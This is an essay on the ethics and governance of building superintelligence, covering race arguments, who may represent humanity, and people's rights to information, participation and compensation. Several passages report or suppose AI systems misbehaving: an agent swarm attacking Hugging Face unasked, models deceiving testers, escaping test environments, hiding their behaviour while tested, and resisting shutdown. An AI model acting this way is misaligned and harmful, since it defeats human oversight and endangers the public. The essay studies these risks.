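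Companies racing to build superintelligence can't all make the world safer by being more careful than their rivals. Suppose five companies are equally likely to build it first, and the risk of catastrophe is 5% if the first company wins, 10% if the second does, and 15%, 20% and 25% for the others. The overall risk is the average, 15%. If the 10% company withdraws, the average for the remaining four rises to 16.25%, so its participation reduces the risk. If the 20% company withdraws instead, the average falls to 13.75%, so the world would be safer without it even though one of its rivals is worse.

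In this example, only companies that are more careful than average make the world safer by taking part, and not all of them can be above average. Even the 10% company might reduce the overall risk by withdrawing. If the other four, with one fewer competitor, took enough extra care to cut their risks by 1.5 percentage points each, the overall risk would be 14.75%, slightly lower than if the company had stayed.

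Each company also has to estimate how careful it is, and the unilateralist's curse applies to these estimates too. People who doubted that they would do better than the existing companies were less likely to start another one, so founders are disproportionately people who rated themselves highly. Häggström suspects that Amodei is driven by glory and ambition more than by money. Outsiders can't check that, but whatever a founder's motives, he is poorly placed to judge whether the world needs his company. Karpf points out that Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing the race.

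### Whether an agreement is available

In January Amodei wrote that he saw no way to persuade authoritarian countries to stop, given the value of AI and the lack of any "meaningful enforcement mechanism". This part of the argument changed most during 2026.

In June, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Its co-founder Jack Clark compared the industry to a car with a gas pedal but no brake (Quartz, 2026). By early September, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI had written that no lab had solved alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace.

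In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for changing course. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the whole internet.

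Amodei's plan has three steps. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and their governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) explains that the second may need an exemption from US antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Amodei thought an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

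The two essays conflict less than they seem to. In January he had already said that stronger evidence of danger might justify much stronger action, and by September he thought he had such evidence. He also still accepted much of the race argument, since he wasn't proposing to stop training models and wanted to slow down without giving up commercial advantage or America's lead. But in January he had called substantial slowing untenable, and eight months later the heads of rival companies endorsed the general idea within hours. If each company assumes that the others will never slow down, none of them finds out whether the others would.

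A lab can endorse a slowdown without slowing down. When Anthropic first raised the idea of a coordinated pause, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that it was a genuine call to slow down, and thought that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". That was before the September essay, but a pause would still require every leading lab to take part and a credible way to show that they had slowed. Anthropic itself described these conditions, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

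Verification matters because better judgement alone won't end a race. The remedies for the unilateralist's curse correct mistakes, but in a race, ten companies could all correctly believe that nobody should build superintelligence and still all build it, because each would rather build than be the only one that stopped. They need an agreement that lets each company check that the others are keeping to it. So a company that uses the race to justify building has a strong reason to seek such an agreement.

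### Justification or excuse

If the argument succeeds, it could justify building superintelligence by showing that doing so is right, or only excuse it by showing that the builders deserve less blame for doing something wrong. Someone who lies in court because a gang has threatened his family, for example, has an excuse.

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons and is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take it. Someone who judges acts only by their results would say George should obviously accept. Williams thought it couldn't be that simple, because people are responsible for what they do in a way they aren't for what others do.

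George has a better case than an AI company. The laboratory exists whether or not he joins it, he knows who would replace him, and he could work slowly. A company that enters the race adds another laboratory and may make the existing ones hurry. Still, if the company did lower the risk to everyone, the people it endangered would have much less to complain about, since they would be in more danger without it. The race argument would then come close to justifying the work that lowered the risk, but it wouldn't justify building faster than was needed to lower it.

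When Amodei called stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", he gave two kinds of reason. The first may excuse him for continuing, while the second is a claimed justification that would remain even if every other country agreed to stop. Someone with only the excuse would want a way out of the race, and the employees who asked the US government in July to help develop the means of slowing AI may be in that position. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei and Pachocki also signed their statement.

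The excuse is weaker for people who chose to enter the race. English courts don't accept threats as a defence from someone who voluntarily joined a criminal gang and should have foreseen that it might threaten him. AI company founders aren't criminals, but they could foresee the competition they now call a trap, and some started companies that intensified it. Their employees have less control. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety staff in September, wrote that many safety researchers feel caught between being replaced by less conscientious people if they stop and possibly taking part in enormous harm if they continue. Benton's departure shows that an individual can get out even if the race goes on.

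Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop building AI if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. This fits the race argument, because a careful company would then be no better than a careless one. But each company will decide for itself whether safe AI is impossible, and the most optimistic one will keep building after the others have stopped.

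## Who may claim to represent humanity

OpenAI declared in its 2018 charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a guardian, manages someone else's affairs and must put that person's interests first. A will, a contract or a court normally appoints one, but nobody appointed OpenAI. Governments make a rival claim. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said in September 2026 that governments rather than technology companies should make the biggest decisions about AI, according to Koopman's *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (2026). But most of the people those decisions would affect can't vote in Britain, the United States or any other country with a leading AI company.

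### Everyone affected or everyone governed

The all-affected principle, a modern relative of the medieval maxim about what touches all, holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects has a right to take part in making it. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz 2015) sets out the reasoning that the philosopher Robert Goodin used in 2007 to work out how far this right extends. Suppose a government must choose between one project that would change only Anna's life and another that would change only Ben's. If only the people whose lives actually change may vote, nobody can know who the voters are until the vote is over, so Anna and Ben both need a vote. And since anyone could spend the same money or time on something else, almost any decision could affect almost anybody. Goodin therefore accepted that the principle means giving "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything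 virtually everywhere in the world". He admitted that this was impractical and treated it as an ideal to approximate.

Lagerspetz objects that Goodin's version of the principle can't decide where one electorate ends and another begins, which is what people wanted the principle for. He also worries about including too many people. If a decision affects 1,000 people and another million can vote on it, the 1,000 no longer govern themselves. Goodin expected the votes of unaffected people to cancel out, but Lagerspetz points out that people often vote from prejudice or a wish to control how others live.

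These objections have little force against a world vote on superintelligence. Building it might kill anyone, and not building it might deny anyone a cure, so the electorate is all of humanity on any reading of the principle. The objections matter more for smaller decisions, such as how a Finnish hospital's chatbot answers its patients, in which voters in Peru should have no say.

The all-subjected principle gives a say to everyone subject to a power, whether or not its decisions change their lives much. The political theorist Arash Abizadeh applies it to borders in *The Democratic Legitimacy of Border Coercion*. A state uses force to keep foreigners out, so foreigners are subject to its border laws. Abizadeh concludes that those laws are legitimate only if foreigners as well as citizens can take part in making them. A reply, *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders*, would limit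 the requirement to people subject to a state's coercion involuntarily and indefinitely. That would exclude a tourist, who can go home.

*The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) discusses a novel in which a billionaire in Texas builds an enormous gun and fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the Earth, which helps some countries and harms others. Under the all-affected principle, the whole world has a say in what he does because it affects everyone, but under the all-subjected principle people abroad have none, because he gives orders to nobody.

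An American law that let companies build superintelligence would not order a farmer in Malawi to do anything, so the all-subjected principle would give her no vote on it, even if the result might kill her. If the United States instead banned superintelligence and enforced the ban in other countries by force, people there would be subject to American power and could claim a vote. The principle would therefore give people abroad a claim to vote on preventing a danger but not on creating it, so it can't be all that determines who should have a say. If AI comes to govern, as Lazar and Pascal fear, everyone will be subject to it, involuntarily and perhaps indefinitely. The principle would then support a vote for everyone, but by that time a vote may be worth very little.

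Goodin argues in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that both principles would now extend the vote far beyond national borders. States affect distant people through war and trade, and they claim the right to prosecute foreigners for acts committed abroad, such as counterfeiting their currency or planning terrorism. He proposes a higher level of government with limited powers, in which everyone whom foreign states affect or command would have a vote, rather than having Malawians elect the US Congress. Local matters would still be decided locally.

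Goodin would give each person one vote in a body that decides many issues, because people's stakes should roughly even out across them. This wouldn't work for a body with a single task, such as a school board, which matters far more to parents than to other residents. A world authority for AI would have the same problem, at least when it dealt with jobs. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, compare ways of weighting votes. One, like Varelius's proposal, gives people more weight the more a decision affects them. Goodin warns, though, that people will exaggerate their stakes if asked to report them. Another gives everyone an equal stock of voting power to divide among decisions as they like, which amounts to one person, one vote when there is only one decision to make.

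### Speaking for people who never chose you

Nobody is about to create Goodin's higher level of government, so for now anyone who speaks for humanity does so without being elected by it. That isn't always objectionable. For example, the singer Bono once said that he represented many Africans who had no voice. He admitted that they hadn't asked him to, and hoped they were glad he did.

The political theorist Michael Saward uses Bono's claim to speak for Africans to argue that representation doesn't come only from elections. People also claim to represent others, and an audience accepts or rejects those claims. In *Making Representations*, Saward holds that such a claim gains some democratic legitimacy if an appropriate constituency accepts it under certain conditions. Bono's claim would therefore need acceptance from those Africans, and applause from a conference of donors would not substitute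 for it.

OpenAI makes its claim about humanity mostly to investors, employees and politicians. Their acceptance matters greatly to the company's success, but they are the audience for the claim rather than its constituency, which is everyone else. Saward's test doesn't require an election, so in principle a company could pass it by consulting people around the world who were free to reject the claim. No company could pass it for people not yet born. Saward's *The representative claim* notes that some theorists want to represent them through stewardship, but unborn people can't say whether they accept a steward.

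Wendy Salkin's *Speaking for Others* (2024) is about informal political representatives, people whom an audience treats as speaking for a group though they were not chosen through any formal procedure. Booker T. Washington became one after a speech in Atlanta in 1895, when many white politicians and donors came to treat him as the spokesman for Black Americans. W. E. B. Du Bois and others rejected his willingness to postpone demands for political rights, but what he said still affected their prospects. Salkin argues that this kind of influence creates duties towards the people represented, such as consulting them and tolerating their criticism, even for someone who never wanted the role.

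The heads of AI companies can easily become informal representatives. In November 2026 Burnham asked Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis what governments should be doing about AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Asking experts that question is sensible, but if ministers start to treat the answers as what the world wants, the two men will be informally representing people they have never consulted. On Salkin's account, they would then have duties to those people but no right to decide for them.

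Fiduciary theory comes closest to giving unelected people a right to represent humanity. Parents have authority over a child who didn't choose them, because the child needs someone to make decisions and the parents must make them for its benefit. The legal scholars Evan Fox-Decent and Evan Criddle argue in *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016) that a state likewise holds its power in trust for everyone subject to it, and that its authority rests on its duties to them, whether or not they agreed to be governed. On their account, states also hold their powers partly on behalf of humanity as a whole, so they owe something to foreigners too.

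The theory explains how a government can have authority over citizens who voted against it or are too young to vote. It gives much less support to a company's claim to act for humanity, because taking on a fiduciary's duties is not enough to gain a fiduciary's powers. Someone who abducts a child doesn't acquire a parent's authority by feeding the child well. The duties are also strict. A trustee normally may not profit from the position without permission, must avoid conflicts of interest, and must account to a court that can dismiss them. OpenAI's charter promises to minimise conflicts of interest, but the company has investors who expect a return, and no court hears complaints from humanity.

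### Being right and being in charge

The philosopher David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing better than other people doesn't entitle anyone to rule them. He calls the step from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy, and his reply to those who take it is: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A financial adviser may know how her neighbours should invest, but that doesn't entitle her to move their savings. By the same reasoning, a company's leaders wouldn't gain authority over superintelligence even if they knew best how to handle it. Estlund thinks political power needs a justification that no reasonable point of view has grounds to reject, and people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are. That is certainly true of AI, where eminent researchers disagree about whether it might kill everyone.

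Estlund also offers an argument that the builders could try to use. After a plane crash, a flight attendant helping the injured orders a passenger to do as she says, and he refuses to accept her authority. Estlund thinks the passenger is under her authority anyway, because it would be wrong of him to refuse, and a wrongful refusal doesn't free him. Estlund calls this normative consent. Builders could likewise say that it would be wrong for humanity to refuse a technology that would save so many lives.

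This argument works only if refusing would be wrong, and the builders' confidence isn't enough to establish that. The flight attendant is trained for the task, the passengers can see the wounded, and she asks little of the man. Declining to risk death for a cure that other people want is not like refusing her request. The comparison fits much better when a government orders companies to stop a dangerous project, since obeying would cost the companies money and protect everyone else.

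Philip Pettit, another philosopher, would object even to a ruler who never made a mistake. He holds that people are unfree whenever someone else has the power to interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never uses it. His example is Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband Torvald adores her and lets her do almost anything she wants, but law and custom in nineteenth-century Norway give him the power to stop her, so her freedom depends on his goodwill. Pettit calls this domination. Torvald's kindness doesn't remove it, so the remedy is a check on his power.

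A company that controlled a superintelligence would have roughly the same relationship to everyone else as Torvald has to Nora in *A Doll's House*. Critics of Pettit, such as Thomas Simpson, reply that his standard is impossible to meet, because under any constitution a large enough group of citizens could unite against a minority. That may be true, but people with ordinary power need soldiers, clerks and taxpayers to cooperate, and any of them might refuse. People with a superintelligence might not need anyone else's cooperation, which makes outside checks more important.

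In *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, Pettit (2004) describes democracy as a way of giving power to public reason, meaning the considerations that everybody in a debate accepts as relevant. His account doesn't require everyone's consent. When the shared reasons don't settle a question, people can use them to agree on a fair way to decide, such as a majority vote of representatives or an impartial umpire. The danger of extinction and the hope of curing diseases are reasons of this kind, but "America must lead" isn't, because a Brazilian has no need to accept it. An unelected body could therefore have a legitimate part in decisions about AI if it relied on reasons that people everywhere could accept and if they could challenge what it did.

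### The claimants and their mandates

Companies, national governments and international bodies all have some authority, but none of them has received it from humanity.

| Claimant | What it may do | Who gave it that power | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board | Run the company within the law | The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit | The foundation, whose directors choose their own successors |
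| US Congress and president | Make and enforce American law | American voters, under the constitution | American voters, and Congress by impeaching the president |
| UN General Assembly | Debate and make recommendations | The states that joined the UN | No one as a body, though each government can replace its delegates |
| G20 | Negotiate and issue joint statements | The governments that take part | No one as a body, though any government can leave |

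### Companies

In October 2025, OpenAI's for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and in 2023 it set up a trust with the power to choose a majority of its directors. These structures may restrain investors, but the people in charge of them answer mainly to each other. Lazar and Pascal argue that a board of directors cannot adequately represent the societies that AGI would transform. They add that once a company has taken tens of billions of dollars from investors, the investors' financial interests will determine its agenda, whatever its corporate structure.

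Altman seems to share some of this worry. In September 2026 he said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu notes, however, that the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware are the nearest thing to public enforcers of OpenAI's duty to humanity. They can go to court if a charity in their state abandons its purpose, and in 2025 they let OpenAI restructure only after it made promises about safety and the foundation's control. Both are elected officials, and the two states they answer to have about 0.5% of the world's population.

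The companies have also consulted the public. In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of deciding how AI systems should behave. Two years later it asked about 1,000 people around the world to judge examples of its models' behaviour, and changed some of its rules as a result. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Roughly half of the public's principles matched Anthropic's own. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's list and later adopted one idea from it, about respecting the rights of disabled people, for its Claude 3 models.

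These exercises had small but real effects. By Saward's test, they might give the companies some claim to speak for the participants on how a chatbot should behave. But the companies chose the questions, could ignore the answers, and did not ask whether anyone should build superintelligence.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 gave the companies' self-government an official blessing. Besides President Trump, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its premise that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The signatories promise four layers of control:

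- The company monitors what its models can do during training and use, and makes sure they don't hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
- A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The layers could catch many mistakes, but they all end with the company's own board. The accord has the company find its own auditor and gives nobody outside the company the power to stop a release. It binds its signatories only morally. Trump compared it to a constitution, Basu reports, but a constitution usually gives the governed some means of holding their rulers to it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, according to the accord's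 text. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start".

Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety, but people who accept responsibility must still answer to someone. Pettit would say that the accord leaves the public to rely on Torvald's good intentions.

### National governments

Governments have a much better claim than companies to represent people, at least their own citizens. Congress can forbid a company to release a model, courts will enforce the law, and voters can replace the legislators who wrote it.

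*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three American proposals that would use this power, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest on permission by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

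Under a rule like Schiff's, someone other than the builder would have to approve a system before its release, as with a new drug. But by then the company has already built the system and may be using it internally, so approval could come too late if the main danger is that a model escapes or helps to build its successor. A regulator would also judge only whether one model was safe enough, not whether Americans want superintelligence at all. And the president can usually dismiss the head of a Commerce Department agency, so a president keen to win the AI race could appoint someone who approved everything.

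An American licence would also lack the agreement of the roughly 96% of humanity who live elsewhere. Under the all-affected principle they should have a say, and under fiduciary theory Congress should at least weigh their interests. Governments sometimes do weigh foreigners' interests. Under Obama, US agencies counted harm worldwide when they estimated the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide. Under the first Trump administration they counted mainly harm to the United States, and under Biden they went back to counting harm worldwide. Foreigners could not vote on any of these changes. They are in the same position as Nora, because a government that protects them out of goodwill can stop when it likes.

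Being elected doesn't entitle a government to speak for humanity, but it does give it a stronger claim to accept risks for its own citizens. An elected government that blocked a dangerous model would be acting for its own citizens and protecting others as well. If it approved the model, it could speak only for its own citizens' willingness to take the risk. China's government can protect the rest of the world just as well by restraining its companies, but it has a weaker claim to accept the risk even for its own citizens, because they have had no free election in which to authorize it to do so.

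### International bodies

Nearly every state has a seat in the UN. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Panel members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Assembly told them to summarise the evidence without prescribing policy, and it excluded military uses of AI from their work. The panel can tell governments what experts know, but it has no power to license or forbid anything.

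A more ambitious proposal came from people with no official power. dw2's *Governance of the transition to AGI* (2025) describes a report on AGI by experts whom the council of former UN General Assembly presidents convened. The experts asked the Assembly to consider an AGI treaty and a UN agency for AGI. The blog compares the council to Britain's House of Lords, though the Lords, unlike the council, can delay a law. As informal representatives in Salkin's sense, the former presidents can raise a question on the world's behalf, but only governments can act on it.

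Burnham has proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies together with the European Union and the African Union. The compact would aim to ensure that people can control AI and step in when it goes wrong, that developers tell governments and the public about risks and incidents, that independent experts can check how developers manage those risks and incidents, and that AI serves good purposes such as medicine. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion.

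The compact would be valuable by Pettit's standard because it would give outsiders information they now lack and someone other than the company to check it. But the four aims assume that companies will go on building, so agreeing to them would not mean agreeing to superintelligence. The G20 has no founding treaty or court, and its statements aren't legally binding. The host also influences who attends. In November 2025 Trump said he would not invite South Africa, a member, to the 2026 summit.

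Burnham says that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future. That describes Britain, but the G20 also includes China and Saudi Arabia, whose people can't vote their rulers out. Excluding them would make the group more democratic, but any agreement would be less useful because China has some of the world's leading AI companies. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham presents Britain as an honest broker. That role is more modest than representing humanity and easier to justify, because a broker brings the parties together and leaves them to agree.

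### A greenlight, or better government

Pascal and Lazar call for a "democratic greenlight, not just guardrails", meaning that the public should decide whether it wants AGI before anyone builds it. Even if the public said yes, Pascal and Lazar would want strong oversight and a publicly funded alternative to the companies' research that is driven only by the public interest. They don't specify who would vote or how the question would be worded, and they write mainly about democracies. A greenlight from American voters, for example, would leave out most of the people at risk.

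The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich is the best-known critic of calls to democratize AI, a phrase that people use in different ways. Companies often use it to mean that more people can use their products. New Global Politics' *Democratizing AI* replies that access is not democracy, which needs a fair and equal way of making decisions together. Himmelreich's target is broader public participation in decisions about AI, from design to deployment. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, makes five objections:

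- Most AI development doesn't involve the kind of power over others that needs democratic legitimacy.
- Participation would duplicate what legislatures, courts and agencies already do.
- It takes time and money, which not everyone can spare, so it creates injustices of its own.
- The public can overlook moral problems too.
- It is the wrong remedy for the injustices, such as biased algorithms, that lead people to ask for it.

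He would rather make existing government more democratic, especially the agencies that carry out the law.

His objections are persuasive about ordinary software. Hardly anyone has time to attend a meeting about every algorithm that sorts job applications, and those who do may not be representative. But his first two objections don't carry over well to superintelligence. A system that could kill or govern everyone involves as much power over others as anything could, and a world decision about it wouldn't duplicate an existing one, because no institution has the authority to make it. His objection about the resources required is also weaker, because greenlighting superintelligence would be a single decision of enormous importance. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, argue more generally that eight common arguments against democratizing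 AI are misconceptions.

The two sides are less opposed than they seem, because legislators could give or refuse Pascal's greenlight through the institutions that Himmelreich wants to strengthen, without asking citizens to attend meetings. But legislators can't give it for people in other countries.

Goodin (2010), in *Global democracy*, suggests starting with limits on what rulers can do and ways of holding them to account. In the history of national democracies, these came first, and votes for everyone came very late. The barons who made King John accept limits on his power in Magna Carta in 1215 did not represent the English people, and most English men could not vote until more than 600 years later. Governments could likewise impose limits on AI companies now, without claiming to speak for humanity.

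## What people are owed before the change

People who live near a chemical works can't each veto it, but in most rich countries they can find out what it stores, object before it gets a permit, move away, and claim compensation if it leaks. None of these rights requires everybody to agree, so people could have similar rights while companies build superintelligence, even if nobody can get humanity's consent to it.

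### Information about risks and plans

The best-developed model is the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on environmental decisions. According to the European Commission, the EU and all 27 of its members have joined. The treaty text, published in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Convention on Access to Information, Public Participation in Decision-Making* (2005), lets anyone ask a public authority for environmental information without giving a reason, and the authority should normally answer within a month. If there is an imminent threat to health, authorities must immediately tell people whatever could help them protect themselves. Authorities may withhold trade secrets and defence matters, but they must interpret these exceptions narrowly, and they may not use commercial secrecy to withhold information about emissions that matter for the environment.

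A similar rule for AI could let a company keep secret a model's design and any weapon recipe that testers got out of it. The company would still have to publish how often the model deceived its testers or escaped from its test environment, which is the closest thing AI has to emissions. People would also need to know what the company plans to build next and what would make it stop.

Human rights law gives some support for this. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* discusses a 2009 case in which the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Romania had violated the right to private and family life by failing to seriously assess certain industrial risks and to inform the public.

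By late 2026 people had part of the information they would need. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents to the state, and the EU has comparable rules for the most powerful models. Companies also publish long safety reports, but usually on the day they release a model, when it is too late to object. The public learns much less about models that companies use only internally. Under the White House accord, monitoring results go to the company's own directors.

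### A voice while the options are open

The Aarhus Convention requires authorities to tell the public about a proposed project early and let people take part in the decision while all options are open. Authorities don't always do so. The EEB, a federation of environmental groups, has compiled cases from the committee that monitors compliance, including some about participation after construction had started or finished (EEB, 2026).

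Authorities must consider people's comments but may still approve the project. People have the right to comment regardless of their citizenship or where they live, which no national election offers. Under a similar rule for AI, a farmer in Malawi could object to a training run in Texas, and an American official would have to consider her objection.

The convention itself wouldn't help her. Neither the United States nor China has joined, legislatures are exempt, and governments may exempt defence projects. It also applies to human health and safety only where something in the environment affects them, such as polluted air, so losing control of an AI system wouldn't be covered.

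Governments have extended the convention to a new technology before. An amendment requires "early and effective information and public participation" before a government decides whether to permit the release of genetically modified organisms. This requirement could apply to AI models with a few words changed. But governments adopted the amendment in May 2005 and it took effect only in April 2025, according to the United Nations' *Amendment to the Convention on Access to Information, Public Participation in Decision-Making* (2025). AI companies expect to build superintelligence in much less than 20 years, so national laws are a more realistic way to give people a say in time.

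Even established rights need defending. Transparency International EU's *Where transparency protects the climate* describes how the legal charity ClientEarth sued the European Commission in September 2025 over new limits on access to the Commission's documents.

For AI, "early" would have to mean before a company trains a much more capable model, because the company may use the model internally long before selling it. A regulator could publish a notice, take comments for two months and give written reasons for its decision. The delay would be short compared with the time needed to plan and build a large data centre. As of December 2026, neither the United States nor China holds such hearings, and the companies' own consultations have mostly been about how chatbots should behave.

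### A real way to decline

People who can't stop a change may still be able to opt out of it, as the Amish in the United States do with cars and the electricity grid. They can do this partly because American law accommodates them. Congress exempted self-employed Amish people from Social Security in 1965, and in 1972 the Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice William Douglas dissented in part because nobody had asked most of the children. Communities that wanted to live without AI would also be choosing for their children, who might grow up unable to manage anywhere else.

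People who want to decline the change individually need hospitals, banks, schools and welfare offices to offer a human alternative at no extra charge. EU data protection law goes some way towards this by giving people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect them. Many countries have no similar right.

Living apart also takes land and an income. Many Amish families sell furniture and farm produce to outsiders, and a community like theirs might not survive if machines made the same goods for almost nothing. Nobody can opt out of the risk of death from AI, even in a country that used its right of self-determination to ban AI at home. A right to decline therefore offers some help to people who object to a changed world, but it doesn't address objections to the danger.

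### A livelihood and a share of the gains

The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which isn't binding, includes a right to protection against unemployment and a right to share in the benefits of scientific progress. The covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, which binds China but not the United States, also includes a right to those benefits.

Property law gives most workers little protection. Constitutions commonly stop governments from taking someone's house without compensation, but a translator's most valuable asset may be her skill, and the law doesn't compensate her if that skill becomes worthless.

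If superintelligence goes well, protecting everyone should take only a small share of the world's output. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) considers a future in which machines could replace almost all human labour and the economy might grow several orders of magnitude faster. The world now produces roughly $14,000 a year per person. If output per person grew tenfold, a tenth of it would give everyone $14,000 a year.

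The difficulty is making sure people can rely on the money. Since 1982 Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor cut the payment to about half what the usual formula would have given, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year. People would be safer owning shares in AI companies, or in a fund that held them, than receiving a payment a government could reduce. They would need to get the shares while they still had the power to bargain for them.

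In late 2026, any share people get of the gains depends mostly on taxes, savings and promises. The OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of OpenAI in the company's restructuring, but the foundation's directors decide what counts as a benefit to humanity. People with savings can buy shares in Anthropic. Unemployment insurance, where it exists, normally lasts for months, on the assumption that people will find other work.

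### Remedy for harm

When a state fails to protect the right to life, human rights law requires it to hold those at fault to account and give victims redress. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that AI developers should be more responsible, not less, when nobody could have predicted what their system would do, because they knew they couldn't predict it and went ahead.

In an ordinary negligence case, the victim has to show that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm. This is difficult when even the company doesn't fully understand its system. A revised EU directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, makes claims easier by treating software, including AI, as a product. The manufacturer must then pay for harm caused by a defect, even if the victim can't prove carelessness.

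Nuclear law in many countries goes further by requiring a reactor's operator to carry insurance and pay for an accident regardless of fault, though it often caps the amount. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), a study of AI harm that crosses borders, draws on work about nuclear liability. A similar scheme could cover a serious AI accident, at least up to the limit of the insurance industry's capacity, which Anthropic has warned investors about.

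The only useful remedy for extinction is an order to stop the dangerous activity beforehand. International law allows for something like this between states. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gave an advisory opinion on climate change. The legal scholar Jutta Brunnée explains in Völkerrechtsblog's *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025) that a state that fails to guard against a serious environmental risk may have to end that failure and not repeat it, even if no harm has followed. A person who fears extinction from AI has no comparable claim against a company. American federal courts hear claims about future harm only if the harm is imminent or there is a substantial risk of it, and a judge could easily find extinction too speculative.

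### New technology as an experiment

A 2016 post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions asks why nobody demanded trials before Apple launched the iPhone, when a new cancer drug needs about ten years of them. The question comes from the Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel's *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), which treats the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society.

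Van de Poel calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of using it to judge its risks and benefits. Google Glass was experimental in this sense, while a bridge of a familiar design is not. Such technologies present a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still change it but don't know what it will do, and by the time they know, it is often too entrenched to change. Most responses try to predict the effects better. Van de Poel would rather introduce the technology gradually and learn from what happens.

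He doesn't think informed consent can govern these experiments, partly because of the veto problem and partly because nobody yet has the information people would need. Instead, he derives 16 conditions from the principles behind the rules for medical research. The table applies seven of them to AI.

| Condition | How far AI companies meet it | Whether it works if failure is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
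| Learn what you can by safer means first | They test models before release | Yes |
| Scale up gradually | Partly, though a new model can be a large jump | Only if smaller failures come first |
| Monitor the effects | Yes, but largely by themselves | Only if someone notices in time |
| Be able and willing to stop | They can withdraw today's models | Not once a system can resist or copy itself |
| Get approval from democratically legitimate bodies | Hardly at all | Yes, if it comes before the dangerous step |
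| Let people withdraw | From the products, not from the danger | No |
| Avoid irreversible harm, or else compensate for it | For some ordinary harms | Compensation is impossible after extinction |

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 was close to what van de Poel has in mind. The company published four versions of increasing size over nine months and looked for signs of misuse between releases. Bostrom's advice to pause before deploying superintelligence also follows this pattern.

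Making the change gradually is sensible if there are warnings before the worst happens. There have already been some with AI, such as the attack on Hugging Face. But a capable model might detect that it was being tested and behave well until it could escape.

A series of releases without a catastrophe is limited evidence that the next one will be safe. If 35 releases in a row cause no catastrophe, and each carries the same independent risk, this rules out only a risk above about 8% per release, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a risk above one in 1,000 with the same confidence would take about 3,000 releases without a catastrophe. Developers would therefore need to understand why their systems are safe, which they can't learn quickly enough by trial and error.

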